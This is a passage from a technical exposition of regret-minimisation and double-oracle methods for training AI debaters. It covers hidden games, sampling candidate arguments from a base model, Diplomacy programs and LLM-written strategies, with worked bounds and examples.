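Chen and colleagues model this situation with a payoff table $A=A_1+\varepsilon A_2$. In $A_1$, the $r$ rows for relevant arguments are all ones, and the other rows are all zeros. Every entry of $A_2$ is 0 or 1. A relevant argument therefore earns about 1 whatever the opponent plays, and an irrelevant one earns at most $\varepsilon$.

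If Alice has low external regret, she must make relevant arguments most of the time, since any one of them would have earned at least $T$. A swap rule can then gain at most $r$ times her internal regret by replacing the $r$ relevant arguments, and little by replacing the others, because she seldom makes them. If she uses Chen et al.'s algorithm, which controls both external and internal regret, her swap regret is at most $2\varepsilon T+O(r\sqrt{T\ln N})$.

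Dividing the bound by $T$ gives a bound on average swap regret whose first term is $2\varepsilon$. If irrelevant arguments can score 0.3, this bound never falls below 0.6, so it is useful only when they score close to zero.

Even then, Alice doesn't need the algorithm. She could ask a pure oracle for the best reply to Bob's first move and play it in every later round. Her payoff in each of those rounds would be at least 1, and no move could give her more than $1+\varepsilon$, so her swap regret would be at most about $\varepsilon T$. The game is easy because all the relevant arguments are about equally good.

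### The hidden game

Buzaglo and colleagues let the good arguments differ much more. In their hidden game, $A=A_0+\rho A_1$, and an unknown set of $r$ actions pays more than every action outside it, whatever the opponent does. This holds, for example, if $A_0$ gives 1 to each good action and 0 to the rest, while $\rho A_1$ adds between 0 and $\rho<1$. With $\rho=2/3$, and scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the vacation game could look like this:

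| Alice's score | Bob: fast passports | Bob: cheap package | Bob: sea breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Price | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Heat | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Any other string | at most 0.4 | at most 0.4 | at most 0.4 |

The hidden set contains the three objections. Alice still has to choose well among them, but she can ignore the other $2^{1000}-3$ strings once she knows which three matter.

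Their algorithm builds up a set $S$ of candidate arguments:

1. Alice starts with one arbitrary argument in $S$.
2. She runs Blum and Mansour's swap-regret method on $S$ alone.
3. For each argument in $S$, she asks an oracle which replacement would have gained most since the last restart. The oracle weights each round by the probability with which she played that argument.
4. If an answer lies outside $S$, she adds it and restarts the method on the larger set.

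Only good arguments can enter $S$ in this way. A good argument $g$ scores more than a bad argument $b$ against each of Bob's moves, so it also scores more against any weighted list of them, and $b$ is never the best replacement. $S$ therefore never holds more than $r$ arguments besides the starting one, and Alice restarts at most $r$ times. A pure oracle is enough for these steps.

Without a hidden set, this learner has no guarantee that holds for every game. Buzaglo et al. therefore combine it with follow-the-perturbed-leader over all $N$ arguments, using a third learner to weight the two. They state an external-regret bound of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for every game, and a swap-regret bound of order $\sqrt{Tr^3\log r}$ for games with a hidden set of size $r$.

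The second bound doesn't depend on $N$. Ignoring constants, reaching an average swap regret of 0.2 would take about 58,000 rounds with ten good arguments and 115 million with a hundred. TreeSwap's guarantee for 1,000-bit arguments requires about $10^{33}$ rounds.

### When the set may grow

In the October 2025 version of the algorithm, however, $S$ grows only during the first $\log T$ rounds. Each round of growth can at most double the set, so this cap limits $S$ to about $T$ arguments even in a game with no hidden set. The cap can also permanently exclude a good argument.

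Suppose the hidden set contains only the passport and price objections, and Alice starts with the passport objection. If the game lasts a million rounds and the logarithm is to base 2, her set can grow only up to round 19. Bob files the cheap package for 19 rounds and fast passports from then on. The passport objection is the best reply in all of the first 19 rounds, so she never adds the price objection. If she plays only within her set, she earns 0.6 in each of the remaining 999,981 rounds, while the price objection would have earned 1. Her external regret is about 400,000, or 0.4 per round, and it grows in proportion to $T$.

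The bound holds again if $S$ grows whenever a best replacement lies outside it. Restarts divide the game into at most $r+1$ intervals. In each interval, every best replacement is already in $S$ until the last round, which adds at most 1 to the regret. Within $S$, Blum and Mansour's method keeps swap regret to order $r\sqrt{L\ln r}$ over an interval of $L$ rounds. The interval lengths sum to $T$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total regret is of order $\sqrt{Tr^3\ln r}$, plus at most $r+1$. Alice can still limit the computation by adding only one argument per round, which keeps $S$ to at most $T$ arguments.

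Capping the number of times the set grows, instead of the round number, would also work for hidden sets of up to $\log T$ arguments. Buzaglo and his co-authors may have intended this, since they bound the size of $S$ by counting expansions.

The combined algorithm still works in the passport example, because follow the perturbed leader searches all $N$ arguments and soon finds the price objection. The cap does not weaken the algorithm's external-regret bound, which depends only on follow the perturbed leader and the learner that sets the weights.

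The swap-regret bound fails in the earlier game, where Alice can check Bob's facts, attack his logic or pass, and every other string scores less than all three. Alice's set starts with checking the facts. Bob makes factual errors for 500,000 rounds and then commits fallacies for 500,000. Checking is best in the first 19 rounds, so her set never grows, and after that only follow the perturbed leader can select anything else. It chooses by total score, so Alice passes in about 450,000 rounds that attacking the logic would have won, which makes her swap regret about 450,000. The published proof leaves out the regret from the last interval, which under the cap contains all but about $\log T$ rounds.

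The combination also has a smaller gap. It requires a strategy that the mixture of the two learners leaves unchanged, but the set-based learner does not define a replacement for arguments outside $S$. When follow the perturbed leader proposes such an argument, some of that argument's probability is lost and no strategy is left unchanged. The calculation above assumes that every such argument is replaced with a member of $S$, which fixes the problem.

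A simpler design would run only the uncapped learner and switch permanently to follow-the-perturbed-leader if $S$ grew larger than some limit $R$. External regret would then be of order $\sqrt{TR^3\ln R}+\sqrt{T\ln N}$ in any game. With 1,000-bit arguments and $R=7$, the two terms are about equal, so Alice would have both guarantees for hidden sets of up to six arguments.

### Double oracle

Growing a small set by adding best replies is an older idea. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm for zero-sum games in 2003. It solves the small game formed by both players' current sets of strategies, uses an oracle to find each player's best reply in the full game, adds these replies to the sets, and repeats until neither player can gain by using a strategy outside them.

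In the original vacation game, suppose Alice starts with the passport objection and Bob with the reply that passports can be issued quickly. Alice loses, so she adds the price objection, and Bob answers with the cheap package. At the equilibrium of this two-by-two game, each player tosses a coin to choose between their two arguments. The heat objection beats both of Bob's defences, so Alice adds it. Bob then adds the sea breeze, and the algorithm has found every argument in the original game. It would have stopped at the same point even if millions of irrelevant strings had also been available.

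Double oracle can work without a hidden set of good arguments, but it can then be extremely slow. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) report that the algorithm usually needs only tens or hundreds of iterations in practice, but they construct games where it needs exponentially many.

In one of these games, each player names a number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the larger number scores 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players name $n-1$. But if the largest number in either set is 5, the best reply is at most 6, because naming 6 scores 2 against 5 and naming anything larger scores only 1. From a random start, the algorithm takes a number of iterations proportional to $n$, or about $10^{301}$ for 1,000-bit numbers. A debate would work this way if the judge were most impressed by a debater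 who slightly outdid the other.

The equilibrium uses only the top number, but the top number is not a hidden set, because it scores 1 against 0 while the number 1 scores 2 against 0. Small support, meaning that a strategy plays only a few actions with positive probability, is therefore a much weaker condition than the one Buzaglo et al. assume.

Sometimes an approximate equilibrium needs far fewer arguments than an exact one. Zhang and Sandholm also consider a string-guessing game, which is the vacation game with $2^k$ objections and a matching defence for each. An exact equilibrium uses every string, but about a hundred are enough to come within about one percentage point, as in the infinite version of the vacation game. Double oracle finds that many in 200 iterations.

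Double oracle computes an equilibrium for both players at once, so it gives no guarantee to a debater whose opponent plays something else. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives such a guarantee by running Hedge on the player's own set of arguments. Whenever the best reply to the opponent's average play since the last restart is outside the set, the algorithm adds it and restarts Hedge. This is nearly the uncapped procedure above, applied to external regret. If the set ends with $k$ arguments, regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{Tk\ln k/2}$. With $k=10$, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 1,150 rounds.

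The bound doesn't assume a hidden set, but $k$ is known only once the game is over, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that $k$ can be as large as $N$. They argue that $k$ should depend mainly on how many actions an equilibrium uses. In 15 games with between 56 and 1,933 strategies, the equilibria used between 1 and 27 of them. In one of these games, the strategies are 888 versions of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, and the equilibrium uses three of them.

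In their experiments on random games, $k$ also levelled off as they gave the learner more strategies. But they held the support size constant by fixing the opponent's number of strategies, whereas in debate both sides' options grow together. The bigger-number game shows that a small support doesn't guarantee a small $k$. The best reply to an average of numbers no larger than 5 is still at most 6, so online double oracle would climb just as slowly.

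Restarting also discards what Alice has learned about her old arguments. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) keeps this information. Because payoffs add up over rounds, after $T$ rounds a new argument's total score against Bob's past moves is $T$ times its score against his average strategy. Alice can therefore calculate the weight Hedge would have given the argument if it had been available from the start.

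Suppose her two old arguments have weights 2 and 1, and the new one has earned a weight of 3. She plays them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a restart would give each 1/3. Because the new argument takes half the probability, it adds $\ln 2$ to the total insertion cost. If that total grows no faster than $k$, the error relative to the discovered arguments is of order $\sqrt{k/T}$, compared with $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$ for online double oracle. At $k=130$, this means about a fifth as many rounds are needed for the same error.

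The guarantee doesn't cover gains from arguments that neither player has discovered. In tests on small poker games and the card game Goofspiel, keeping the history often helped. But when Wang and colleagues made the best replies noisy, giving the history full weight did worse than restarting in two of the three games. Giving it less weight improved the results, but the best weight varied from game to game. A debater whose oracle is an imperfect language model would have the same difficulty.

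### Small approximate equilibria always exist

Every game has an approximate equilibrium that uses relatively few actions, whether or not it has a hidden set. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that for any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, there is an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly from a list of about $12\ln N/\epsilon^2$ actions. (The list may repeat an action.)

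The proof draws the list at random from an exact equilibrium. For a zero-sum debate, a shorter version of the proof gives a smaller bound on the list's length. Suppose we draw $k$ arguments from Alice's equilibrium strategy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a particular reply by Bob brings the list's average payoff more than $\epsilon/2$ below the value of the game is at most $e^{-k\epsilon^2/2}$. Bob has $N$ replies, so the chance that any of them does is at most $Ne^{-k\epsilon^2/2}$. This is below 1 once $k>2\ln N/\epsilon^2$, so there must be a list for which no reply does. The same reasoning gives a list for Bob, and neither player can then gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating.

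With 1,000-bit arguments and $\epsilon=0.1$, the general theorem gives lists of about 832,000 arguments, and the zero-sum version about 139,000. A computer could easily store either list, but finding one is much harder because the proof starts from an exact equilibrium that nobody knows. Lipton and colleagues suggest searching all pairs of lists, which takes time of order $N^{O(\ln N)}$. Hazan and Koren's lower bound applies to these games too, so even with a pure oracle, finding a short list sometimes takes at least about $\sqrt N$ steps.

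The arguments on the list also need not be good in the hidden-game sense, since each may lose to some reply.

If a game's payoff matrix has low rank, the game has an exact equilibrium in which each player uses only a few arguments. For example, if the judge's score is a sum of 100 terms, each multiplying a feature of Alice's argument by a feature of Bob's, the matrix has rank at most 100. Lipton et al. show that each player then needs at most 101 arguments. If the scores only roughly follow such a formula, the equilibrium is approximate.

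### Whether debates have such arguments

The hidden-game condition is hard to meet in debate, which Irving and colleagues designed so that opponents could find flaws in each other's arguments. If the judge only declares a winner, one argument scores strictly higher than another only when it wins and the other loses, so a good argument must win and a bad one must lose, whatever the reply. The two sides of a zero-sum debate can't both have arguments that always win. A hidden set that offers any interesting choice therefore needs a judge who gives graded scores or probabilities.

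The problem remains if we treat complete debating policies as actions. An honest debater may well have a policy that wins whatever Bob says. But another policy that fails only after one unusual reply does just as well against every other reply, so the winning policies don't form a hidden set.

Experiments on language models as judges give some indirect evidence about the size of the hidden set. If each answer had a single quality score, and a judge's preference depended only on the difference between two scores, the best answer would do better than every other answer against any opponent. The hidden set could then consist of that answer alone. Cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, rule out this kind of scoring.

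Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in a judge's preferences among answers from three models at a time. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they found cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally strong. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, they found cycles on 21% to 23%. When they averaged preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models.

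A few close competitors that beat one another in cycles and are all much better than everything else would fit the hidden game quite well. But three answers to an instruction are far fewer than all possible arguments, both judges are now old, and no answer in the experiment was written in reply to another. The experiment also doesn't test whether there is a clear gap between the good answers and the rest.

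Paraphrases make such a gap unlikely if each string counts as a separate action. Suppose a good argument has 20 places where either of two words would do. That gives it about a million versions, all nearly equally good, and the hidden set must include them all. With $r$ equal to a million, the swap-regret bound reaches an average of 0.2 only after about $3\times10^{20}$ rounds, ignoring constants.

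An algorithm that adds arguments only as it needs them may avoid most of these versions. Dinh and colleagues also analyse a rule that adds an argument only if it would have gained at least $\sqrt L$ over the $L$ rounds since the last restart. After 10,000 rounds without a restart, a paraphrase would have to win at least 100 more debates than any argument already in the set. The rule increases regret by at most $\sqrt{kT}$, and $k$ is then closer to the number of different points than to the number of different wordings.

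## Sampling candidate arguments from a language model

The methods that build up a small set of arguments still need an oracle to search all $2^{1000}$ strings for the next one. In practice, designers usually skip that search and sample $k$ candidate arguments from a base model (the language model that training starts from). They then run a regret-minimising algorithm on those $k$ and ignore all other arguments. With 20 candidates, Hedge needs a table of 20 numbers, and its bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after 150 rounds.

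That bound covers only regret against the candidates. In the vacation game, suppose the base model suggests the passport and price objections to Alice and the two matching defences to Bob, but never the heat or the sea breeze. Both players end up choosing between their two candidates with equal probability, and Alice wins half the time. She has no regret against her candidates, but the heat objection would have won every round, so her regret against all arguments is half a win per round, however long she plays.

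### Candidate moves in Diplomacy

The method has its best record in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them simultaneously. A unit has about 26 legal orders on average, so a player with ten units has around $10^{14}$ possible moves. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe SearchBot, a program for the version of the game without messages. On each turn, it does the following:

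1. A network trained on 46,148 human games lists the likeliest moves for every player, usually five per unit.
2. To score a combination of moves, the program plays on for two or three turns, with the network choosing for everyone, and then estimates the final result.
3. It runs regret matching, a relative of Hedge that plays each candidate in proportion to its positive regret, for 256 to 4,096 iterations.
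4. It draws its move from the last iteration's strategy.

A player with ten units thus considers 50 moves out of $10^{14}$. In 116 anonymous games against people, SearchBot averaged 26.6% of the points, where an equal share is 14.3%. Even with two candidate moves, SearchBot did much better than the network alone.

Regret matching came close to a Nash equilibrium within the candidate game, but closeness there doesn't measure closeness to equilibrium in the full game. Gray and colleagues trained one network to imitate SearchBot and another to beat the imitation, and the second scored at least 42% against six copies of the first. The imitation is weaker than SearchBot, though, and two leading human players averaged only 5.7% against SearchBot itself. Any weakness in SearchBot could also come from something other than missing candidates, since it plans a single turn and assumes human-like play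 afterwards.

If the network's list lacks a good move, the move has to be added some other way. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that moves drawn uniformly at random were almost never useful. Its program instead changes a few orders in moves that are already good and adds the best result to the list, as in double oracle. The equivalent in debate would be to make small changes to a strong argument.

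In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), Cicero averaged more than twice the human players' score over 40 games of full Diplomacy, with messages. It is a weaker precedent for debate than it seems, because its planner chooses military orders rather than sentences. A language model then writes messages to fit the plan, and filters reject those that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor.

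### The Consensus Game

Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, did run a regret-minimising algorithm over strings. They started from the observation that a language model may give one answer when asked a question and then reject that answer when asked whether it is correct. Their game reconciles the two, with the same model supplying both players, a generator and a discriminator:

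1. For a multiple-choice question, the candidates are the options. For an open question, the model samples 10 or 20 answers.
2. A coin toss, seen only by the generator, says whether to give a correct or an incorrect answer.
3. The generator picks a candidate.
4. The discriminator sees the candidate and guesses how the coin fell.
5. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

Unlike debaters, these players want the same thing, and any shared code gives them a perfect score. They could agree to call Nairobi the correct answer to where Barack Obama was born. Jacob and colleagues therefore charge each player for moving away from its starting strategy, which comes from the model's own probabilities. The charge is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

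$$\mathrm{KL}(q,p)=\sum_i q(i)\ln\frac{q(i)}{p(i)},$$

which is zero when $q$ and $p$ are equal and large when $q$ often plays something that is rare under $p$.

Write $v$ for the result of the coin toss, $y$ for a candidate and $\pi_t$ for the generator's strategy in iteration $t$. Let $Q_t(y\mid v)$ be half the average probability that the discriminator has so far given to $v$ after seeing $y$. The generator's next strategy is

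$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid v)\ \propto\ \exp\left\{\frac{Q_t(y\mid v)+\lambda\ln\pi_1(y\mid v)}{1/(\eta t)+\lambda}\right\},$$

and the discriminator's update mirrors it. This algorithm, piKL, comes from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), which used it to keep game-playing programs close to human play. With $\lambda=0$, it is Hedge.

Suppose the candidates are Alaska and Bali. The generator initially picks Alaska 40% of the time when asked for a correct answer and 60% of the time when asked for an incorrect one. The discriminator initially considers Alaska correct with probability 0.8 and Bali with probability 0.3. With $\lambda=\eta=0.1$, the values Jacob and colleagues used, the two players settle on Alaska as the correct answer with about 99% probability, because the discriminator's initial preference for Alaska was stronger than the generator's for Bali.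 Settling on Bali as the correct answer is also an equilibrium here, even with the penalty for departing from the starting strategies. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on those starting strategies.

The procedure runs for 5,000 iterations of about 40 microseconds each and makes no further calls to the language model. The players' regret grows only with the logarithms of the number of iterations and the number of candidates. This regret is measured in the game with the penalty included, and only relative to the sampled candidate arguments.

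The results were best where the candidates were certain to include the right answer. On the multiple-choice ARC-Challenge science questions, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters scored 58.3% when Jacob and colleagues ranked the options by the final discriminator, and 47.3% when they ranked them by the model's original probabilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model had to sample its own 20 candidates, the same method scored 15.1%, against 14.7% for a majority vote. The method can't answer a question correctly if none of the 20 samples is right, although the models were also small and the problems were hard for them.

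### Starting Hedge from the base model

Sampling favours arguments that the base model considers likely. Hedge can also favour them, without discarding the rest, by starting from the base model's distribution $p_0$ instead of equal probabilities. After $t$ rounds, it plays argument $i$ in proportion to $p_0(i)e^{\eta U(i)}$, where $U(i)$ is again the total that $i$ would have earned.

The proof of Hedge's bound needs one change. The inflated payoffs now add up to $\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i p_0(i)e^{\eta U(i)}$. For any comparison strategy $q$, the concavity of the logarithm gives

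$$\ln\sum_i q(i)\,\frac{p_0(i)}{q(i)}\,e^{\eta U(i)}\ \ge\ \eta\sum_i q(i)U(i)-\mathrm{KL}(q,p_0),$$

and the rest of the proof goes through as before. Regret against $q$ is therefore at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,p_0)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

If $q$ always makes the same argument, the divergence is $\ln(1/p_0(i))$. This is 13.9 for an argument to which the base model gives probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and 693 for a uniform start over 1,000-bit strings. With the best learning rate for each, average regret against that argument falls to 0.1 in about 700 rounds from the base model and 35,000 from the uniform start. The learning rate needn't be exactly right. At $\eta=0.4$, which suits an argument of probability $2^{-20}$, the regret bound for an argument of probability $2^{-40}$ is still about 0.15 after 700 rounds.

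Starting from the base model also handles paraphrases, which made hidden sets so large. If a good argument has a million wordings, each with probability $2^{-40}$, their combined probability is about $2^{-20}$. If $q$ chooses among them at random, the divergence is again about 13.9, so Alice does nearly as well as the average wording, just as if the million wordings were a single argument.

In piKL, by contrast, the base model's influence never fades. As $t$ grows, the probability of playing argument $i$ approaches a value proportional to $p_0(i)e^{Q(i)/\lambda}$, where $Q(i)$ is the argument's average payoff rather than its total. Suppose an argument of probability $2^{-20}$ always wins and all the others win half the time. With $\lambda=0.1$, piKL multiplies its relative weight by at most $e^5$, or about 148, so it still plays the argument less than once in 5,000 rounds. Hedge with $\eta=0.4$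 plays it more than half the time after about 70 rounds.

There are reasons to accept this drawback. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that programs trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Their Diplomacy program, Diplodocus, combined a version of piKL with self-play. Among players who took part in more than two games of a 200-game tournament, two variants of Diplodocus had the highest average scores. A debater also has to stay intelligible to its judge, but the stronger the anchor, the weaker the evidence its low regret provides about unusual arguments.

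### Regret against the best fraction of arguments

In *A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm*, Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu (2009) argue that the single best action is a poor benchmark when many actions are nearly as good. They rank all $N$ actions from highest to lowest total payoff and measure the player's shortfall against the action ranked $\epsilon N$. This shortfall is called regret to the top $\epsilon$-quantile, or quantile regret, and it equals ordinary external regret when $\epsilon=1/N$.

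The previous bound implies a bound on Hedge's quantile regret. If $p_0$ is uniform over all $N$ actions and $q$ is uniform over the best $\epsilon N$, the divergence is $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. With the right learning rate, quantile regret is then at most $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\epsilon)/2}$, which does not depend on $N$.

This is less helpful for sentences than it looks, because the best millionth of all 1,000-bit strings contains about $2^{980}$ strings, nearly all gibberish, and the worst of these sets the benchmark. The fraction must instead be taken from the base model's output. If $q$ is the base model restricted to the best millionth of its output, the divergence is again 13.8, and Alice competes with the best one in a million arguments that the model would produce.

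Setting Hedge's learning rate requires knowing $\epsilon$ in advance. Chaudhuri and colleagues developed NormalHedge, which has no learning rate and controls quantile regret for every $\epsilon$ at once. It plays only actions that have done better than the learner. They tested it on 126 distinct actions, each duplicated many times. The number of copies affected the performance of two older algorithms, because their settings depend on $N$, but not that of NormalHedge.

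However, its bound has an extra term of order $\ln^2N$. For $2^{1000}$ arguments, ignoring constants, this term alone would take nearly five million rounds to fall to 0.1 per round. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015) removes the $\ln^2N$ term, and its bound is of order $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\epsilon)}$ apart from a term that grows very slowly with $T$.

### How many samples it takes

These bounds are on the number of rounds, and the computation is again the harder part. If the base model produces an argument with probability $p$, then the probability that it doesn't appear in $k$ independent samples is $(1-p)^k$, or about $e^{-pk}$. Sampling it at least once with probability $1-\delta$ therefore takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/p$ samples.

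| Probability of the argument | Samples for a 50% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 727,000 | 3.1 million | 4.8 million |
| $2^{-60}$ | $8\times10^{17}$ | $3\times10^{18}$ | $5\times10^{18}$ |

With 4.8 million candidates, Hedge needs only about 770 rounds to bring average regret down to 0.1, because the number of rounds grows with $\ln(1/p)$ while the number of samples grows with $1/p$. With 20 samples, there is a 95% chance that at least one comes from the best 14% of the base model's output. With 10 samples, there is the same chance of getting one from the best 26%.

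Alice can also play Hedge's distribution without storing candidates. She draws an argument from the base model and accepts it with probability $e^{\eta(U(i)-U_{\max})}$, where $U_{\max}$ is the highest total score of any argument. If she rejects it, she draws again. When the base model produces the best argument with probability $p$, this takes at most $1/p$ draws on average, because she always accepts the best argument. She has to know or estimate $U_{\max}$ and compute each drawn argument's total score against Bob's whole record.

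Some common sampling settings make certain arguments impossible to generate. Jacob and colleagues sampled only tokens that were both among the 50 most likely and in the smallest group with a combined probability of at least 0.9. An argument that needs a token outside these limits at any point has probability zero, so drawing more samples will never produce it.

### Arguments the base model almost never writes

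A cleverer algorithm might seem able to avoid the $1/p$ samples, for instance by learning from mediocre arguments where the good ones are. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that in general it can't. They consider a learner that can sample responses from a base model, or from reweighted versions of it, and pay to have some of them scored. Its target $\pi^\star$ is the policy with the highest average score after a charge of $\beta$ times the divergence from the base model. The difficulty depends on the coverage coefficient,

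$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)},$$

which is how much likelier any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is under the target than under the base model.

Their lower bound uses one prompt and one hidden good response. The base model rarely produces it, and reweighting helps only if the learner already knows roughly which direction to reweight in. The learner can either try directions, of which there are exponentially many in the number of features $d$, or draw about $C$ samples and wait. Unless it has at least an eighth of all possible responses scored, the number of samples must be of order

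$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ C\big\}$$

when scores differ by at most 1.

The middle term reflects the charge. $C$ cannot exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. If the only good response is much rarer than one in 22,000, even the target policy rarely produces it. The search is then easier only because the objective no longer requires finding that response.

An algorithm can need scores for far fewer responses than it samples. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, which draws many pairs of responses but requests scores only when a pair differs from earlier ones in some new combination of features. It then fits a formula for the score, uses rejection sampling to reweight the base model by that formula, and has some of the results scored to correct the formula. The number of scores is polynomial in $d$ and doesn't depend on $C$, while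 the number of samples is proportional to $C$, up to other factors. In debate, this would save the judge's time but use more computation, which is usually a good trade.

The lower bound applies to debate, because a debater whose opponent always makes the same statement faces exactly this problem. The guarantee for SpannerSampling is harder to apply, because it assumes that differences in score are linear in the features and that a response's average score never changes. In debate that average can change, because Bob changes his replies as he learns.

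Sampling an argument in smaller steps can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If each word of a 20-word argument has probability 1/2, the whole argument has probability $2^{-20}$, but a learner who could tell after each word whether the argument was still on track would need only a few samples per word. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind, using coverage per token rather than per response, provided the target policy can also be written token by token in terms of the known features. But it is often hard to tell from a half-finished argument whether it will win.

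Prompting is another way around the bound, because it changes the base distribution, but someone has to think of the relevant topic first. If Alice thinks to ask the model for objections to Bali's climate, the objection about heat may go from appearing in one sample in a billion to one in three.

### Best-of-$k$ as an approximate best reply

The simplest way to choose among the $k$ candidates is to play the one with the best record against Bob. This is best-of-$k$ sampling, and it is a best reply in the quantile sense, meaning that the chosen argument is in the best fraction $\epsilon$ of the base model's output with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$.

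Used in every round, however, this method is a form of follow the leader. Drawing new samples each round makes the choice random, but it still favours the leader when $k>1$. In the earlier game, two arguments alternate between winning and losing so that the leader always fails. Suppose the base model writes each of them half the time. Alice draws $k$ candidates and plays the one with the better record, so she avoids the leader only when all $k$ draws are the other argument, which has probability $2^{-k}$. With $k=1$ she has almost no regret. With $k=2$ she wins a quarter of the rounds, and her regret over 101 rounds is about 25. With $k=10$ it is about 50. Taking more samples increases her regret in this game because it makes her more predictable.

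Best-of-$k$ always picks the candidate with the highest total, whether it leads by half a point or by a thousand. Alice can fix this by adding Gumbel noise, divided by $\eta$, to each candidate's total before choosing, as in follow the perturbed leader. For large $k$, this approximates Hedge with the base model as its starting distribution.

For Diplomacy, Gray and colleagues built BRBot, which uses the same kind of candidate list as SearchBot but plays the best reply to the human-imitation network. Against six copies of that network, BRBot scored 69.3% and SearchBot 52.7%. BRBot did worse than SearchBot when the two played each other, because its replies were computed for the network and SearchBot hedges. One SearchBot among six BRBots scored 17.2%, while one BRBot among six SearchBots scored 11.1%. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), which trained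 networks on sampled best replies, reports that the randomness of sampling helped in Blotto, a simpler game.

### Language models that write whole strategies

Instead of sampling replies blindly, a designer can show a language model the opponent's strategy and ask it to write a better one. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, do this with programs. Their method is a form of double oracle for symmetric zero-sum games:

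1. The existing programs play each other, which fills in a payoff table.
2. A solver finds an equilibrium mixture of them.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules and the source code, or a summary, of the programs in the mixture, and writes a program to beat it.
4. In some versions, the model revises its program in the light of test results, up to ten times or through an evolutionary search called AlphaEvolve.
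5. The new program joins the set. The whole cycle runs 20 times.

They tested the final mixtures in 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from old competitions, and in 100-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, against three fixed opponents. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average score (higher is better) and the average loss to the worst opponent (lower is better).

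| Method | Rock-paper-scissors | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, from summaries | 130 / 67 | 40 / 20 |
| AlphaEvolve | 51 / 25 | 49 / 4 |
| Same cycle with trained neural networks | −109 / 423 | 13 / 58 |
| Regret-minimisation baseline | 165 / 16 | 40 / 0 |

The language model was a far better source of replies than the neural networks trained to produce them. The regret-minimisation baselines were harder to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, the baseline did better on both measures than either version in the table. Poker used a different baseline, an equilibrium strategy computed in advance, so it did not lose to any opponent on average. AlphaEvolve's programs had a higher average score than this baseline because they won far more from an opponent that always calls (110 compared with 62), although they won less from one that always folds (42 compared with 57).

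Showing the model the opponents' strategies mattered most, because a model without this information just samples from its prior. When Hennes and colleagues removed the strategies from the prompt in rock-paper-scissors, the worst loss rose from 67 to 614.

Double oracle's guarantee holds only in part, because the mixture is an equilibrium among the programs written so far but not necessarily in the full game. If the model's replies always came within $\delta$ of the best possible, stopping when a new reply gained less than $\epsilon$ would give an approximate equilibrium of the full game with error $\epsilon+\delta$. But nobody has a bound on $\delta$, and the model's failure to write a better program doesn't show that none exists. The losses in the table don't show this either, because they cover only 43 opponents in one game and three in the other.

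*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses strategies written in plain language, which are closer to a debater's. In each round, a language model summarises each player's past strategies, then writes each player a new strategy in response to the other players' summaries. After four rounds, each player's final strategy is a summary of that player's own strategies. The same model then plays the games by following these final strategies.

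The experiments compared nine methods on 13 games and negotiations, including Connect Four, Kuhn poker and an ultimatum game. In a tournament between the methods, fictitious play had the highest average score, 0.533, while prompting the model to reason about the other players' thinking scored 0.527. The difference was clearer when an attacker had ten rounds to adapt to a frozen strategy. The lowest score under attack averaged 0.421 for fictitious play and 0.369 for reasoning about others. A version of fictitious play that replied only to the opponent's latest strategy averaged 0.374, so most of the improvement seems to come from replying to the opponent's whole record.

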